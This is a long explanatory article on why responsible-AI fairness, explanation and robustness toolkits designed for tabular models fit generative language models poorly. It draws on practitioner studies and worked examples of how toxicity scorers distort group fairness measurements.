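# Why responsible-AI toolkits from tabular machine learning transfer poorly to generative models

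## What tabular responsible-AI toolkits do and what they assume

Responsible-AI toolkits are software libraries of metrics, algorithms and tests for checking machine-learning models. Some measure whether a model treats social groups unequally, some explain individual predictions, and some test how easily an attacker can fool the model. Companies and university groups released most of them between about 2018 and 2022, when public concern centred on models that score people for loans, jobs or parole. These are tabular models, which read a row of named features, like a line in a spreadsheet, and return a class, a score or a number.

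Generative models produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt. They do not supply some of the inputs that fairness and explanation libraries built for tabular models require. Which inputs are missing, and how much that matters, depends on how those libraries work.

### Fairness toolkits

The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in May 2018. The toolkit is meant for data scientists choosing between models and policymakers deciding whether to accept a finished one (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018). Its typical use case is a public agency that has the resources to act on only a few people. A model gives everyone a risk score, and the agency selects the top k. The action may be help, such as housing assistance for people at risk of homelessness, or punishment, such as a housing inspection that ends in fines. Aequitas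 audits the selection by comparing each group with a reference group that the user chooses.

IBM Research released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) give mortgage lending, hiring and prison sentencing as the high-stakes uses that concerned them. The first version had over 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, which are procedures for reducing a gap between groups. It also had an interface to seven datasets, all of them tables: census incomes, German credit records, criminal reoffending, bank marketing and three versions of a medical expenditure survey.

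Fairlearn began as a Microsoft project in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) organise the toolkit around the harms a system does to people. Allocative harm comes from giving or withholding a resource or an opportunity. Their example is a system that recommends patients for a care programme and is less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health. Quality-of-service harm arises when a system works worse for one group than for another, such as a vision system that makes more errors on images of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. Representational harm, which means demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group, fits neither category and becomes much harder to ignore when a model writes prose.

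### Explanation and robustness toolkits

Explanation tools deal with a single case, such as why an applicant got a particular score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how one such tool, LIME, explains a text classifier's prediction. LIME treats the document as a bag of words, deletes words at random to make many variants, and runs the classifier on each variant. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The explanation is the few words with the largest weights in the linear model.

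Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This reliance was not apparent from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

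SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), came from the same university a year later. It starts from the prediction one would expect knowing nothing about the case. It then divides the difference between that and the actual prediction among the features, using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Suppose a loan model averages 0.30 over all applicants and returns 0.55 for one of them. SHAP might attribute +0.20 to her income, +0.10 to her years at the same address and −0.05 to her existing debt, for a total of 0.25. LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, which means they give each part of the input a share of the credit for the output.

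AI Explainability 360, which IBM released in 2019, contains eight explanation methods and two metrics for evaluating them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) justifies this variety with the example of a bank loan. A loan officer checking a recommendation needs to see similar applicants, a rejected applicant wants to know what he could change, and an executive wants a simpler model that approximates the whole system. Each needs a different algorithm to explain the same approve-or-reject model.

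Robustness tools look for inputs that make a model fail. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is another IBM library from 2018, and much of it concerns evasion attacks, in which an attacker changes an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, put this in exact terms. A classifier C assigns an input x to one of K classes. The attacker looks for a perturbation ρ(x) such that

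C(x + ρ(x)) ≠ C(x), with ‖ρ(x)‖ₚ small.

The subscript p specifies how to measure the size of a perturbation. With p = 0, the size is the number of input values the attacker changes; with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value. A typical robustness metric reports the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

Counterfit is a command-line tool that automates attacks from ART and from TextAttack, a similar library for text. Microsoft released it in May 2021 and has since replaced it. Before the release, Microsoft had surveyed 28 organisations about how they secured their AI systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, routinely used Counterfit against production services.

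Some of these tools handle more than tables. LIME works on documents and photographs, and the mathematics of ART is mostly about images. The fairness libraries are narrower. Bellamy and colleagues left room in AIF360 for a separate class of unstructured data, but six years later *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported that neither AIF360 nor Fairlearn attempts to work on language or vision. The OxonFair toolkit does, but it enforces fairness only in binary classification, so the classifier can take text as input but must return a yes or a no. Text input was therefore a manageable problem. The harder requirement is that the output be a class from a short list or a single number, as it is in every one of these tools.

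### The data behind a fairness metric

Fairness toolkits have the strictest input requirements. The usual notation has four letters. X stands for the features, the facts about a person that the model reads. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or religion on which unequal treatment is restricted or of concern. Y is the label, the recorded correct answer. Ŷ, pronounced "Y-hat", is the model's prediction. A few rows from an invented hiring dataset show all four:

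| Applicant | Years of experience (X) | Test score (X) | Group (A) | Qualified (Y) | Selected (Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 82 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 79 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 71 | B | 0 | 0 |

(The attribute and the first group share a letter only by accident of convention.)

To load such a table into AIF360, the user has to specify which columns hold the features, the labels and the protected attributes, which group counts as privileged, and which label value is favourable, meaning good for the person who receives it. Fairlearn's main class, MetricFrame, requires only one or more metric functions and three arrays, for Y, Ŷ and A. It splits the data by group or combination of groups, computes each metric on every slice, and reports the differences or ratios between the results. The calculation uses neither the features X nor the model, so MetricFrame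 will produce a number from anything that fills the three arrays, whether or not that number is meaningful.

The arrays assume a particular view of a population. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare a statistical population to a static table whose rows are individuals and whose columns are measured characteristics. Sampling from the population means picking rows at random. They acknowledge that real populations change over time and react to what people do to them. The table is therefore a simplification even for a credit-scoring model. In the formal set-up, a prediction cannot influence the outcome, yet a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in and keep her enrolled.

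### Three criteria of fairness

A group fairness metric compares a model's outputs or errors across groups. Bellamy and colleagues relied on dozens of these metrics because they believed no single one suits every context. But Barocas and colleagues argue that the many proposed metrics reduce to essentially three conditions. Each is a statement of statistical independence. The notation "U ⊥ V" means that knowing V gives no information about U.

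Independence, Ŷ ⊥ A, requires the prediction to be unrelated to the group. For a yes-or-no decision this comes down to equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b.

It is also commonly called demographic parity. It uses no label, so anyone who can see the decisions and the groups can check it. But without a label, it can't show whether people were chosen equally well from each group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. This satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen hires will tend to do worse, giving their group a bad track record.

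Separation, Ŷ ⊥ A given Y, requires the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the true and false positive rates must match across groups. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of qualified people the model selects, and the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of unqualified people it selects. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, illustrate the condition with a university science programme. If one group had better science teaching at school, more of its members may qualify, and separation permits the programme to admit more of them, as long as qualified students from every group have the same chance of admission.

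Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A given Ŷ, requires the label to be independent of the group among people who received the same prediction. Selected applicants from every group must be equally likely to be qualified, and the same must hold for rejected applicants. The requirement for selected applicants is equal precision, where precision is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

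Separation and sufficiency depend on having correct values of Y. Barocas and colleagues warn that labels often record existing inequality, in which case satisfying separation achieves nothing. Hiring is an awkward example because a firm seldom learns how the people it turned away would have performed.

### A worked hiring example

Suppose a model screens 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and somebody has established which applicants are qualified. In group A, 60 applicants are qualified, and the model selects 45 of them and 5 unqualified applicants. In group B, 40 are qualified, and the model selects 28 of them and 2 unqualified applicants.

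| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 45/60 = 0.75 | 28/40 = 0.70 | 0.93 |
| False positive rate | 5/40 = 0.125 | 2/60 = 0.033 | 0.27 |
| Precision | 45/50 = 0.90 | 28/30 = 0.93 | 1.04 |

Independence fails because applicants from group B are selected at 60% of the rate for group A. A common rule of thumb, which some writers connect with American law on disparate impact, sets the minimum at 80%. Saleiro and colleagues build this rule into Aequitas with an adjustable threshold τ. A ratio passes if it lies between τ and 1/τ, or between 0.8 and 1.25 when τ = 0.8.

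The other rows are less clear-cut. A qualified applicant has nearly the same chance of selection in either group, 75% against 70%, so the ratio is well inside the band. The false positive ratio of 0.27 is outside it, but rests on only five people in group A and two in group B. Precision is almost equal. But Aequitas reports its complement, the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected people who are unqualified. This is 0.10 for group A and 0.067 for group B, a ratio of 0.67, which is outside the band. The same selections therefore pass if the auditor compares precision and fail if the auditor compares false discovery rates. The rejected applicants also count against sufficiency, since 70% of those in group A are unqualified, compared with 83% in group B.

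In general, even a better model could not satisfy every fairness metric at once. Suppose the model had exactly the same error rates in group B as in group A. It would select 75% of group B's 40 qualified applicants, which is 30 people, and 12.5% of its 60 unqualified ones, which is 7.5 on average. Precision in group B would then be 30/37.5, or 0.80, against 0.90 in group A. Separation would hold but sufficiency would not, purely because the groups have different shares of qualified people. Saleiro and colleagues cite the general results behind this arithmetic. When they gave the toolkit to data scientists and policymakers before release, both groups complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which one fitted their problem. Saleiro and colleagues advise looking at false positives when the decision hurts people and false negatives when it helps them. A job offer helps people,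 so the figures to compare are the shares of qualified applicants whom the original model rejects, which are 25% in group A and 30% in group B.

Users of these toolkits therefore faced hard choices long before generative models arrived, but they could at least compute every number in the table.

### How a large language model differs

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model that takes a prompt and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text until the software draws a marker that ends the answer. A single step resembles classification, with one class for each token, but a whole answer does not, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows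 about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just twenty tokens, and a great many of them may be acceptable replies to the same prompt. An early draw also affects everything after it. If a reference letter opens with "diligent" instead of "brilliant", the probabilities for the rest of the letter shift, so the same prompt can yield a noticeably different letter on the next run. Decoding settings such as temperature control how random the draws are, with a low temperature concentrating them on the most likely tokens.

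LLMs also have a wider range of uses. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers developed the fairness frameworks on structured data with specific uses, such as predicting loan defaults, and that LLMs have no comparably narrow set of uses. People ask them to assess résumés, edit emails, answer general questions and write software. A firm that once had a screening model may now have an LLM that summarises applications, drafts interview questions and writes the rejection letters. If the firm asks it only for "select" or "reject", the task is closed, meaning it has a fixed set of answers, and the hiring table still applies almost unchanged. Anthis and colleagues observe that much of the early research on LLM fairness used closed tasks like this, although companies do not mainly sell LLMs as replacements for conventional classifiers. In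 open-ended generation, where many different outputs are acceptable and nobody has listed them beforehand, Ŷ has no obvious value.

### Seven assumptions

The older tools rest on the following assumptions, though no single tool needs all of them.

1. The set of possible outputs is fixed. ART numbers the classes from 1 to K, and a selection rate is a count of one particular answer.
2. There is a known label. Separation and sufficiency both compare the prediction with a correct answer; independence manages without one.
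3. The protected attribute has a column of its own, so that software can sort people into groups before it compares them.
4. The rows come from a defined population. Without one, a rate of 0.30 is not a rate of anything, and SHAP has no average prediction to start from.
5. The output is repeatable. LIME deletes a word, runs the model again and attributes the change in the output to the missing word, which makes sense only if the output would otherwise have stayed much the same.
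6. Distance between inputs means something. LIME weights its variants by closeness to the original, and ART defines a successful attack by the smallness of the change. For pixels the ruler is easy to choose. For sentences it is less obvious, since "not" is a short word.
7. Each decision concerns one person. A row in the hiring table is an applicant, and the prediction in that row decides what happens to that applicant. Anthis and colleagues note that the texts and images an LLM-based system produces often correspond to no particular individual.

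## How practitioners have used the tabular toolkits

The toolkits should work best on lending and hiring models, which come close to meeting all seven assumptions. If practitioners struggled to use the toolkits even on these models, text generation cannot be the only reason they struggle now. The evidence comes from public code, interviews and surveys, and it is patchy, partly because companies seldom publish the code they use to make decisions.

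### Fairness libraries in public code

Das and colleagues looked for actual use of 13 open-source Python libraries, including AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas. In March 2025 they searched GitHub and found 1,885 repositories that mentioned at least one of the libraries. Many of these only named a library in a comment, imported it without calling it, or referred to unrelated software with the same name. After checking the code automatically and then by hand, they had 204 repositories left.

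Of these 204 projects, 144 (70.6%) used a library for learning or exploration. These were mostly tutorials and toy services, and tutorials on reducing bias made up 45% of the whole collection. The other 60 (29.4%) dealt with a practical problem: 32 made predictions, 20 analysed data or models, and 8 helped to build or run models. Credit approval and monitoring services were the most common applications. Other projects predicted which patients would stay in clinical care, which businesses would fail and where public procurement was at risk of corruption. These applications are close to the uses the toolkits' designers had in mind.

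Some of the 60 may be exercises as well. One project predicts how long patients will stay in hospital and uses Aequitas to compare them by race and gender. Its code includes the comment "Is there significant bias in your model for either race or gender?", which reads like a question from a course assignment.

The split between learning and application could be wrong in either direction. Das and colleagues left out applied projects with only one contributor, which lowers the applied share. But they also searched only ordinary Python files, not notebooks, which combine code with text and results. Most of the learning projects they found were in notebooks, so they probably missed more tutorials than applications. Public code also doesn't show what happens inside companies, where a bank, for example, could run Fairlearn on its loan model every night without leaving any trace on GitHub.

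Both kinds of project increased in number over the years. Das and colleagues warn that they had no baseline for this growth. Machine-learning projects of every kind also increased over the same period, so the share that use a fairness library may not have changed.

None of the projects described generates text. The closest one tests fairness algorithms on clinical records that include text. The search started from a list of libraries for auditing predictions, so it would miss a team that tested its chatbot with another tool or its own scripts. The result therefore doesn't show that developers of generative models ignore fairness.

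A code search is a better measure of a toolkit's use than popularity figures are. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* that AIF360 had 1,600 stars on GitHub in 2022 and Fairlearn had 1,200, but a star is a bookmark that takes one click. Download counts may overstate use, since automated servers may download a library again each time they rebuild a program, or understate it, since a company may download a library once and share copies internally. Neither figure shows whether anyone computed a metric or acted on it. Even among repositories whose code contained a library's name, only about one in nine made it into the final 204.

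### What the applied projects measured

In one project that Das and colleagues describe, a developer used AIF360 to examine the Metropolitan Police's use of force, and the toolkit worked more or less as intended. The developer loaded a table of incidents and specified a yes-or-no label (whether possession of a weapon was a factor) and a protected attribute (the person's ethnicity, coded as 1 or 0). AIF360 then compared a classifier's predictions across the two groups. Its measures included disparate impact, which is a ratio of selection rates, and the average odds difference, which is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Next, the developer applied reweighing, which gives each combination of group and label its own weight in the training data, and measured the bias again.

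Of the 60 applied projects, only 10 called a ready-made group fairness metric. Fifty relied on what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, general-purpose figures such as the number of false positives. None used a metric for subgroups, such as older women, or for individual fairness, which checks whether similar people get similar treatment.

The first two categories are hard to tell apart, because a developer who counts false positives separately for each group and compares the counts is effectively using a group fairness metric. Some of the 50 may have done this, but they still didn't use most of the available metrics.

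The libraries also contain 24 mitigation methods of three kinds. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing changes the predictions of a finished model. In-processing accounted for 45% of the uses that Das and colleagues counted, pre-processing for 38% and post-processing for 17%. Projects working on the same problem did not settle on one kind of method, and the credit approval projects used all three kinds between them. Several methods did not appear in the count, including one that randomly flips predictions until the groups have equal selection rates.

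Post-processing, the least popular kind, is the only kind a team can use without access to the training data or the training process. Most of these developers had that access. About two-thirds of all 204 repositories applied a fairness library at the data stage, before training a model, and 43% applied one after evaluating the model, with many doing both. A company that rents a model from a supplier can usually apply one only at the later stage.

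### What users asked about

Das and colleagues also collected 4,212 messages (989 issue reports and 3,223 comments) from the GitHub pages of 11 of the libraries. They used software to group the messages by vocabulary, then labelled the groups by hand and merged them into ten topics. A third of the messages were about datasets, for instance what to do when one produced an error. Another 20% asked for or gave opinions, and 12% were about choosing and handling features, including how to use several protected attributes together. Only 1% were about troubleshooting.

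They conclude that users often don't know what fairness means in their own setting or which method to choose. That is plausible, and people who tried Aequitas before its release had the same complaint. But the messages are weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest. Maintainers use the same pages as users, and the "opinion" topic includes their discussions about whether to rely on another package or change how they develop the software. More than half of the messages came from Fairlearn alone. Observing users directly helps show where they go wrong.

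### First attempts with Fairlearn and AIF360

Deng and colleagues studied 11 industry practitioners who had all faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each received data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. In an interview of about an hour, they then explored Fairlearn and AIF360, chose one and tried to apply it to their models while thinking aloud.

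Before opening either toolkit, nine of the 11 practitioners identified sex as a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, a well-known mistake called "fairness through unawareness". Other columns can carry much of the same information, so a model may still treat the groups differently without using the column for sex. None of the seven considered whether any remaining columns might be proxies.

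The toolkits also changed which problem people tried to solve. Seven participants had started with a regression model, which predicts a number such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification when they saw that both toolkits supported it better, one because it made Fairlearn's example notebook easier to follow. Switching loses information, because a model that sorts students into "needs tutoring" and "does not" treats a student just below the cut-off the same as one far below it. Only two participants objected to choosing a problem to suit the software. So practitioners were forcing their tasks into a yes-or-no format even when the data was a small table and the alternative was predicting a single number.

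Most participants copied their code straight from the tutorials. Only one tried to think through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would imply. Copying example code is normal in programming, but an example about loans may contain a definition of fairness that makes little sense for tutoring.

Time pressure in the study may explain some of this. Participants had about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar toolkits, and people do better with practice. But they said they would work much the same way in their jobs. In a separate survey of practitioners, 14 of the 24 who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with such problems.

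Eight participants liked that Fairlearn's commands resemble those of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library they used every day, and several praised a dashboard that displayed the results as charts. Fairlearn's developers had stopped work on the dashboard by the time the study came out. The specific complaints are now out of date, since both toolkits have had years to change, but users of any version can still make the mistakes of deleting the sensitive column and copying someone else's metric.

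### Why developers adopt a toolkit

For *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people with programming skills, mostly in the United States and Europe, to find out what distinguishes people who use fairness toolkits, or intend to, from people who don't. The survey gave priority to people who already knew about such toolkits, so it can't show how common the toolkits are.

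Participants rated their agreement with statements about factors such as how useful the toolkits are and how easy they are to learn. Voria and colleagues then estimated how strongly each factor predicted the intention to use a toolkit and the reported frequency of use. The coefficients below work like regression weights. A value of 0.5 means that when a factor rises by one standard deviation, the outcome tends to rise by half a standard deviation, if the other factors stay the same.

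| Factor | Intention to use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 0.465 | indirect, through intention |
| Habit | 0.323 | about 0.45 |
| Organisational support | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.091 (not significant) |
| Ease of use | 0.056 (not significant) | not tested |
| Influence of other people | 0.011 (not significant) | not tested |
| Enjoyment | −0.067 (not significant) | not tested |
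| Intention to use | – | 0.161 |

(For the effect of habit on use, Voria and colleagues print 0.543, but the test statistic and standard deviation beside it fit a value of about 0.45.)

Respondents intended to use a toolkit if they expected it to work, and habit was the best predictor of use. The second finding is close to circular, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't show how the habit began. Voria and colleagues take the results as a sign that developers adopt toolkits on their own judgement, with little regard for peers or employers. The data don't establish this, because a coefficient that is not significant may still reflect a real effect that 181 answers were too few to detect. The coefficient linking organisational support to use had a p-value of 0.09, not far from the usual threshold of 0.05.

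This result also seems to conflict with the survey by Deng and colleagues, in which 22 of 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness at all. Both results could hold if employers mostly decide whether fairness work happens, and developers who are already doing it choose their own tools.

### Fairness work in ordinary projects

Interviews with 26 practitioners support that reading. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) describes how fairness entered their projects, which spanned 23 countries and fields including finance, telecommunications, health care and computer vision. The recruitment messages didn't mention fairness, so the sample should contain fewer fairness enthusiasts than those of the other studies.

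At most three of the 26 participants used an explicit fairness metric. One of them named Fairlearn, which he used to visualise the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Boufaied and colleagues classified 12 participants as doing little or no fairness evaluation and 11 as relying on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. Another table in the paper lists 8 and 16 for these groups, so the exact split is uncertain. Participants sometimes equated fairness with accuracy. One said of a Covid-19 dataset that a model with accuracy above 80% was fair.

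Attempts to improve fairness were just as uneven. Eleven participants had no technique for it, and seven rebalanced or resampled their data. Only two worked on the model itself, and one of them used LIME and SHAP to see which features influenced its decisions. One chatbot developer, who also had no metric, compared answers to the same question in test cases for Christian and Muslim users.

Sixteen of the 26 practitioners did not consider fairness when weighing performance, usability and deadlines, and sixteen put missing product features ahead of it. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said it would lose priority unless somebody wrote it into the product requirements. Four treated it as a core value, and two of these said they would extend a deadline for it. A better library would do little for most of these teams, because nobody had asked them to measure fairness,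 and the same would be true if they were building a chatbot.

Twenty-six people with an average of four and a half years' experience can't represent the whole industry. Many of them also worked with images, signals or language, and the tabular toolkits offered little for such data. But Boufaied and colleagues found no clear differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions.

### The trend across industry

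Deng, who led the study of Fairlearn and AIF360, later reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practice with Balayn and other colleagues in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). Their findings were more encouraging. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, that the work had become more professional and routine, and that companies were increasingly adopting toolkits, guidelines and documentation, although many practitioners still lacked training and organisational support.

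The review also describes a continuing shortage of tools tailored to particular applications, fields, and the pipelines in which teams design, build and deploy their models. The problem had already appeared in the 2022 toolkit study, where one participant found no fairness methods for a recommendation system in either toolkit, and a survey respondent had trouble applying AIF360 to models that did not make a yes-or-no prediction. Neither was generating text. Because the libraries were general-purpose, both had to work out for themselves what a group, an error or a favourable outcome meant in their product, which is harder to do for a chatbot.

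The review's evidence of "more adoption" is mainly that more practitioners have told researchers about it. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies. Only three studies used contextual inquiry to observe people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and just nine included anyone from Asia. The collection ends in August 2025, so it misses more than a year in which companies put generative models into many more products.

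## Measuring group fairness when the output is free text

Suppose the firm from the hiring example gives its applicants a chatbot that drafts their cover letters. The firm may still know whether each applicant belongs to group A or B. But a cover letter has no recorded correct answer, so the Y column is empty, and each cell in the Ŷ column contains 300 words of prose.

Without the label Y, neither separation nor sufficiency can be measured, and substitutes for the label don't help much. The firm could record whether each applicant got an interview, but that depends on the applicant and the employer as well as the letter. It could compare each draft with a letter by a professional writer, but a good draft may share no sentences with that letter.

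Independence needs no label, but it compares how often each group receives a particular Ŷ, and every letter may be different. Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, conclude that group fairness metrics built on class labels do not carry over to LLMs. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) similarly observe that statistical parity, another name for independence, applies only where there is a classification decision.

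Chu and colleagues suggest looking instead at embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. By this measure, "doctor" should be no closer to male words than to female ones. But this doesn't test the output, and a model with a skewed representation of "doctor" might still write equally good letters for everyone. In *Bring Your Own Prompts*, Bouchard (2024) cites evidence that embedding measures correlate poorly with the harms that appear in a model's output. The more common solution is to convert the output text into a number.

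### From text to a rate

An evaluator chooses prompts that concern each group, then generates several responses to each prompt because the output varies from run to run. A scorer, which may be a classifier, a word list, a human rater or a second LLM, converts every response into a number or a class. The evaluator then calculates a rate for each group, such as the share of toxic responses, and compares the rates. The scored data would fit into Fairlearn's MetricFrame, with the scorer's output in the Ŷ column.

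*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) follows this procedure with three scorers. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, rates each text for several kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and the text counts as toxic if the highest rating exceeds 0.5. VADER gives a sentiment score from −1 to 1. The third scorer, also a classifier, labels the "regard" in a text as positive, neutral or negative. For each label, the evaluators subtract one group's share of texts from the other's, for example women's from men's, and then average the sizes of the three gaps.

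How an evaluator combines responses also affects the result. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes two common summaries. The toxic fraction is the share of all responses that are toxic, and the toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 responses to a prompt is toxic. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses about group A and 2% of those about group B are toxic, and that the responses are independent. The gap in toxic fraction is one percentage point. But the toxicity probability is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, for group A and 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, for group B, a gap of more than 17 points. Both gaps are correct, so a reader's impression of the model could depend heavily on which one is reported.

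### How scorers go wrong

When responses are scored for harm, whether each one is actually harmful serves as a kind of label, and the scorer can misclassify a response. The scorer is therefore a classifier whose error rates can differ between groups.

For years the standard toxicity scorer was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate LLMs. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion, a definition poorly suited to a cover letter. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a letter's score would depend on little more than its opening paragraph. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the service rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic.

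Jigsaw also retrained Perspective API's model without publishing a log of the changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Rescoring the same responses also changed the ranking of 37 models in a widely used benchmark. The API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to check old evaluations by rerunning them.

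Other commercial services have similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services in 2024 with over five million queries. It compared false positive and false negative rates across groups, which amounts to testing the scorers for separation. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written texts whose hatefulness is implicit, with no slurs or threats. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in it but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's text moderation service flagged too much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, only 200 of which were hateful, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts were false alarms. Amazon's and OpenAI's services did better overall. All five may have changed since, but an evaluator who used one of them in 2024 to compare a model's texts about different religions would have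 measured mostly the scorer's errors.

Toxicity detectors outside commercial services show the same pattern. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports that their accuracy ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the model and on which group the text was about. The models were also about 20% more accurate on text written by GPT-3 than on text written by people, so a model's accuracy on human comments may not predict its accuracy on LLM output. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that, at every threshold, a toxicity model wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in standard American English, so changing the threshold can't remove the difference.

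Sentiment classifiers and word lists are easy to run, but they miss harms that don't involve negative language. Chu and colleagues describe an investigation in which ChatGPT wrote reference letters for people called Kelly and Joseph, presenting Kelly as warm and well regarded and Joseph as a natural leader and role model. A toxicity classifier would flag neither letter, and a sentiment classifier would probably rate both as very positive. A word list would detect the difference only if it already included "warm" and "leader". Word lists also ignore context, so "nurse" counts the same in "she is a nurse" and "she never wanted to be a nurse".

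Human raters can recognise a stereotype that nobody has listed, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) starts from earlier findings that ratings vary partly with the rater's social background. Who is on the panel can therefore affect a group's measured rate, and a majority vote hides the disagreement. Asking an LLM to judge as a member of a particular group would cost much less than recruiting a panel, but averaged over groups, these prompts had little apparent effect on instruction-tuned models.

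LLM judges are now a common compromise. Eloundou and colleagues used one to compare ChatGPT's responses to the same request from users with different names, over millions of chats. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of response pairs across random English prompts, but above 2% for story-writing with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers subtracted reverse stereotypes, such as advising John to be a nurse and Mary to be a doctor, to remove random variation in the responses. This would also remove judge errors that were equally common in both directions. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with human ratings for gender but less strongly for race, so the race results are less certain.

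A judge can also miss most of what it is supposed to find. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge monitoring transaction agents caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. A report of zero defects from such a judge gives almost no information about how many there are.

### A gap created by the scorer

An invented example shows how scorer error can affect a comparison. A model writes 10,000 texts about each of two groups, and 4% of the texts about each group are harmful. The scorer flags 80% of the harmful texts for both groups. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless texts about group A and 6% of those about group B, perhaps because it reacts to group B's name.

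| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful texts flagged (80%) | 320 | 320 |
| Harmless texts | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Harmless texts flagged (1% and 6%) | 96 | 576 |
| All texts flagged | 416 | 896 |
| Measured rate of harm | 4.2% | 9.0% |

The measured rate for group B is more than twice the rate for group A, and the whole difference comes from the scorer. Almost two-thirds of the flagged texts about group B are harmless. Generating more text would only make the estimates of these wrong rates more precise.

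The same scorer can also hide a real fourfold gap. If 8% of the texts about group A and 2% of those about group B are harmful, the measured rates are 7.3% for A and 7.5% for B.

False positives cause such large errors here because harmful text is rare. With 24 harmless texts for every harmful one, even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than correct detections. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule that the effect of false positives on the relative error depends on the false positive rate divided by the true rate of harmful text. As developers make harmful output rarer, the same scorer becomes less adequate for measuring it.

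### Correcting the rates

If the scorer's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. Let θ be the true rate of harm, s the share of harmful texts that the scorer flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags. The measured rate p is

p = θs + (1 − θ)f,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

For group A this is (0.0416 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), and for group B it is (0.0896 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06). Both equal 0.04, so the false gap disappears.

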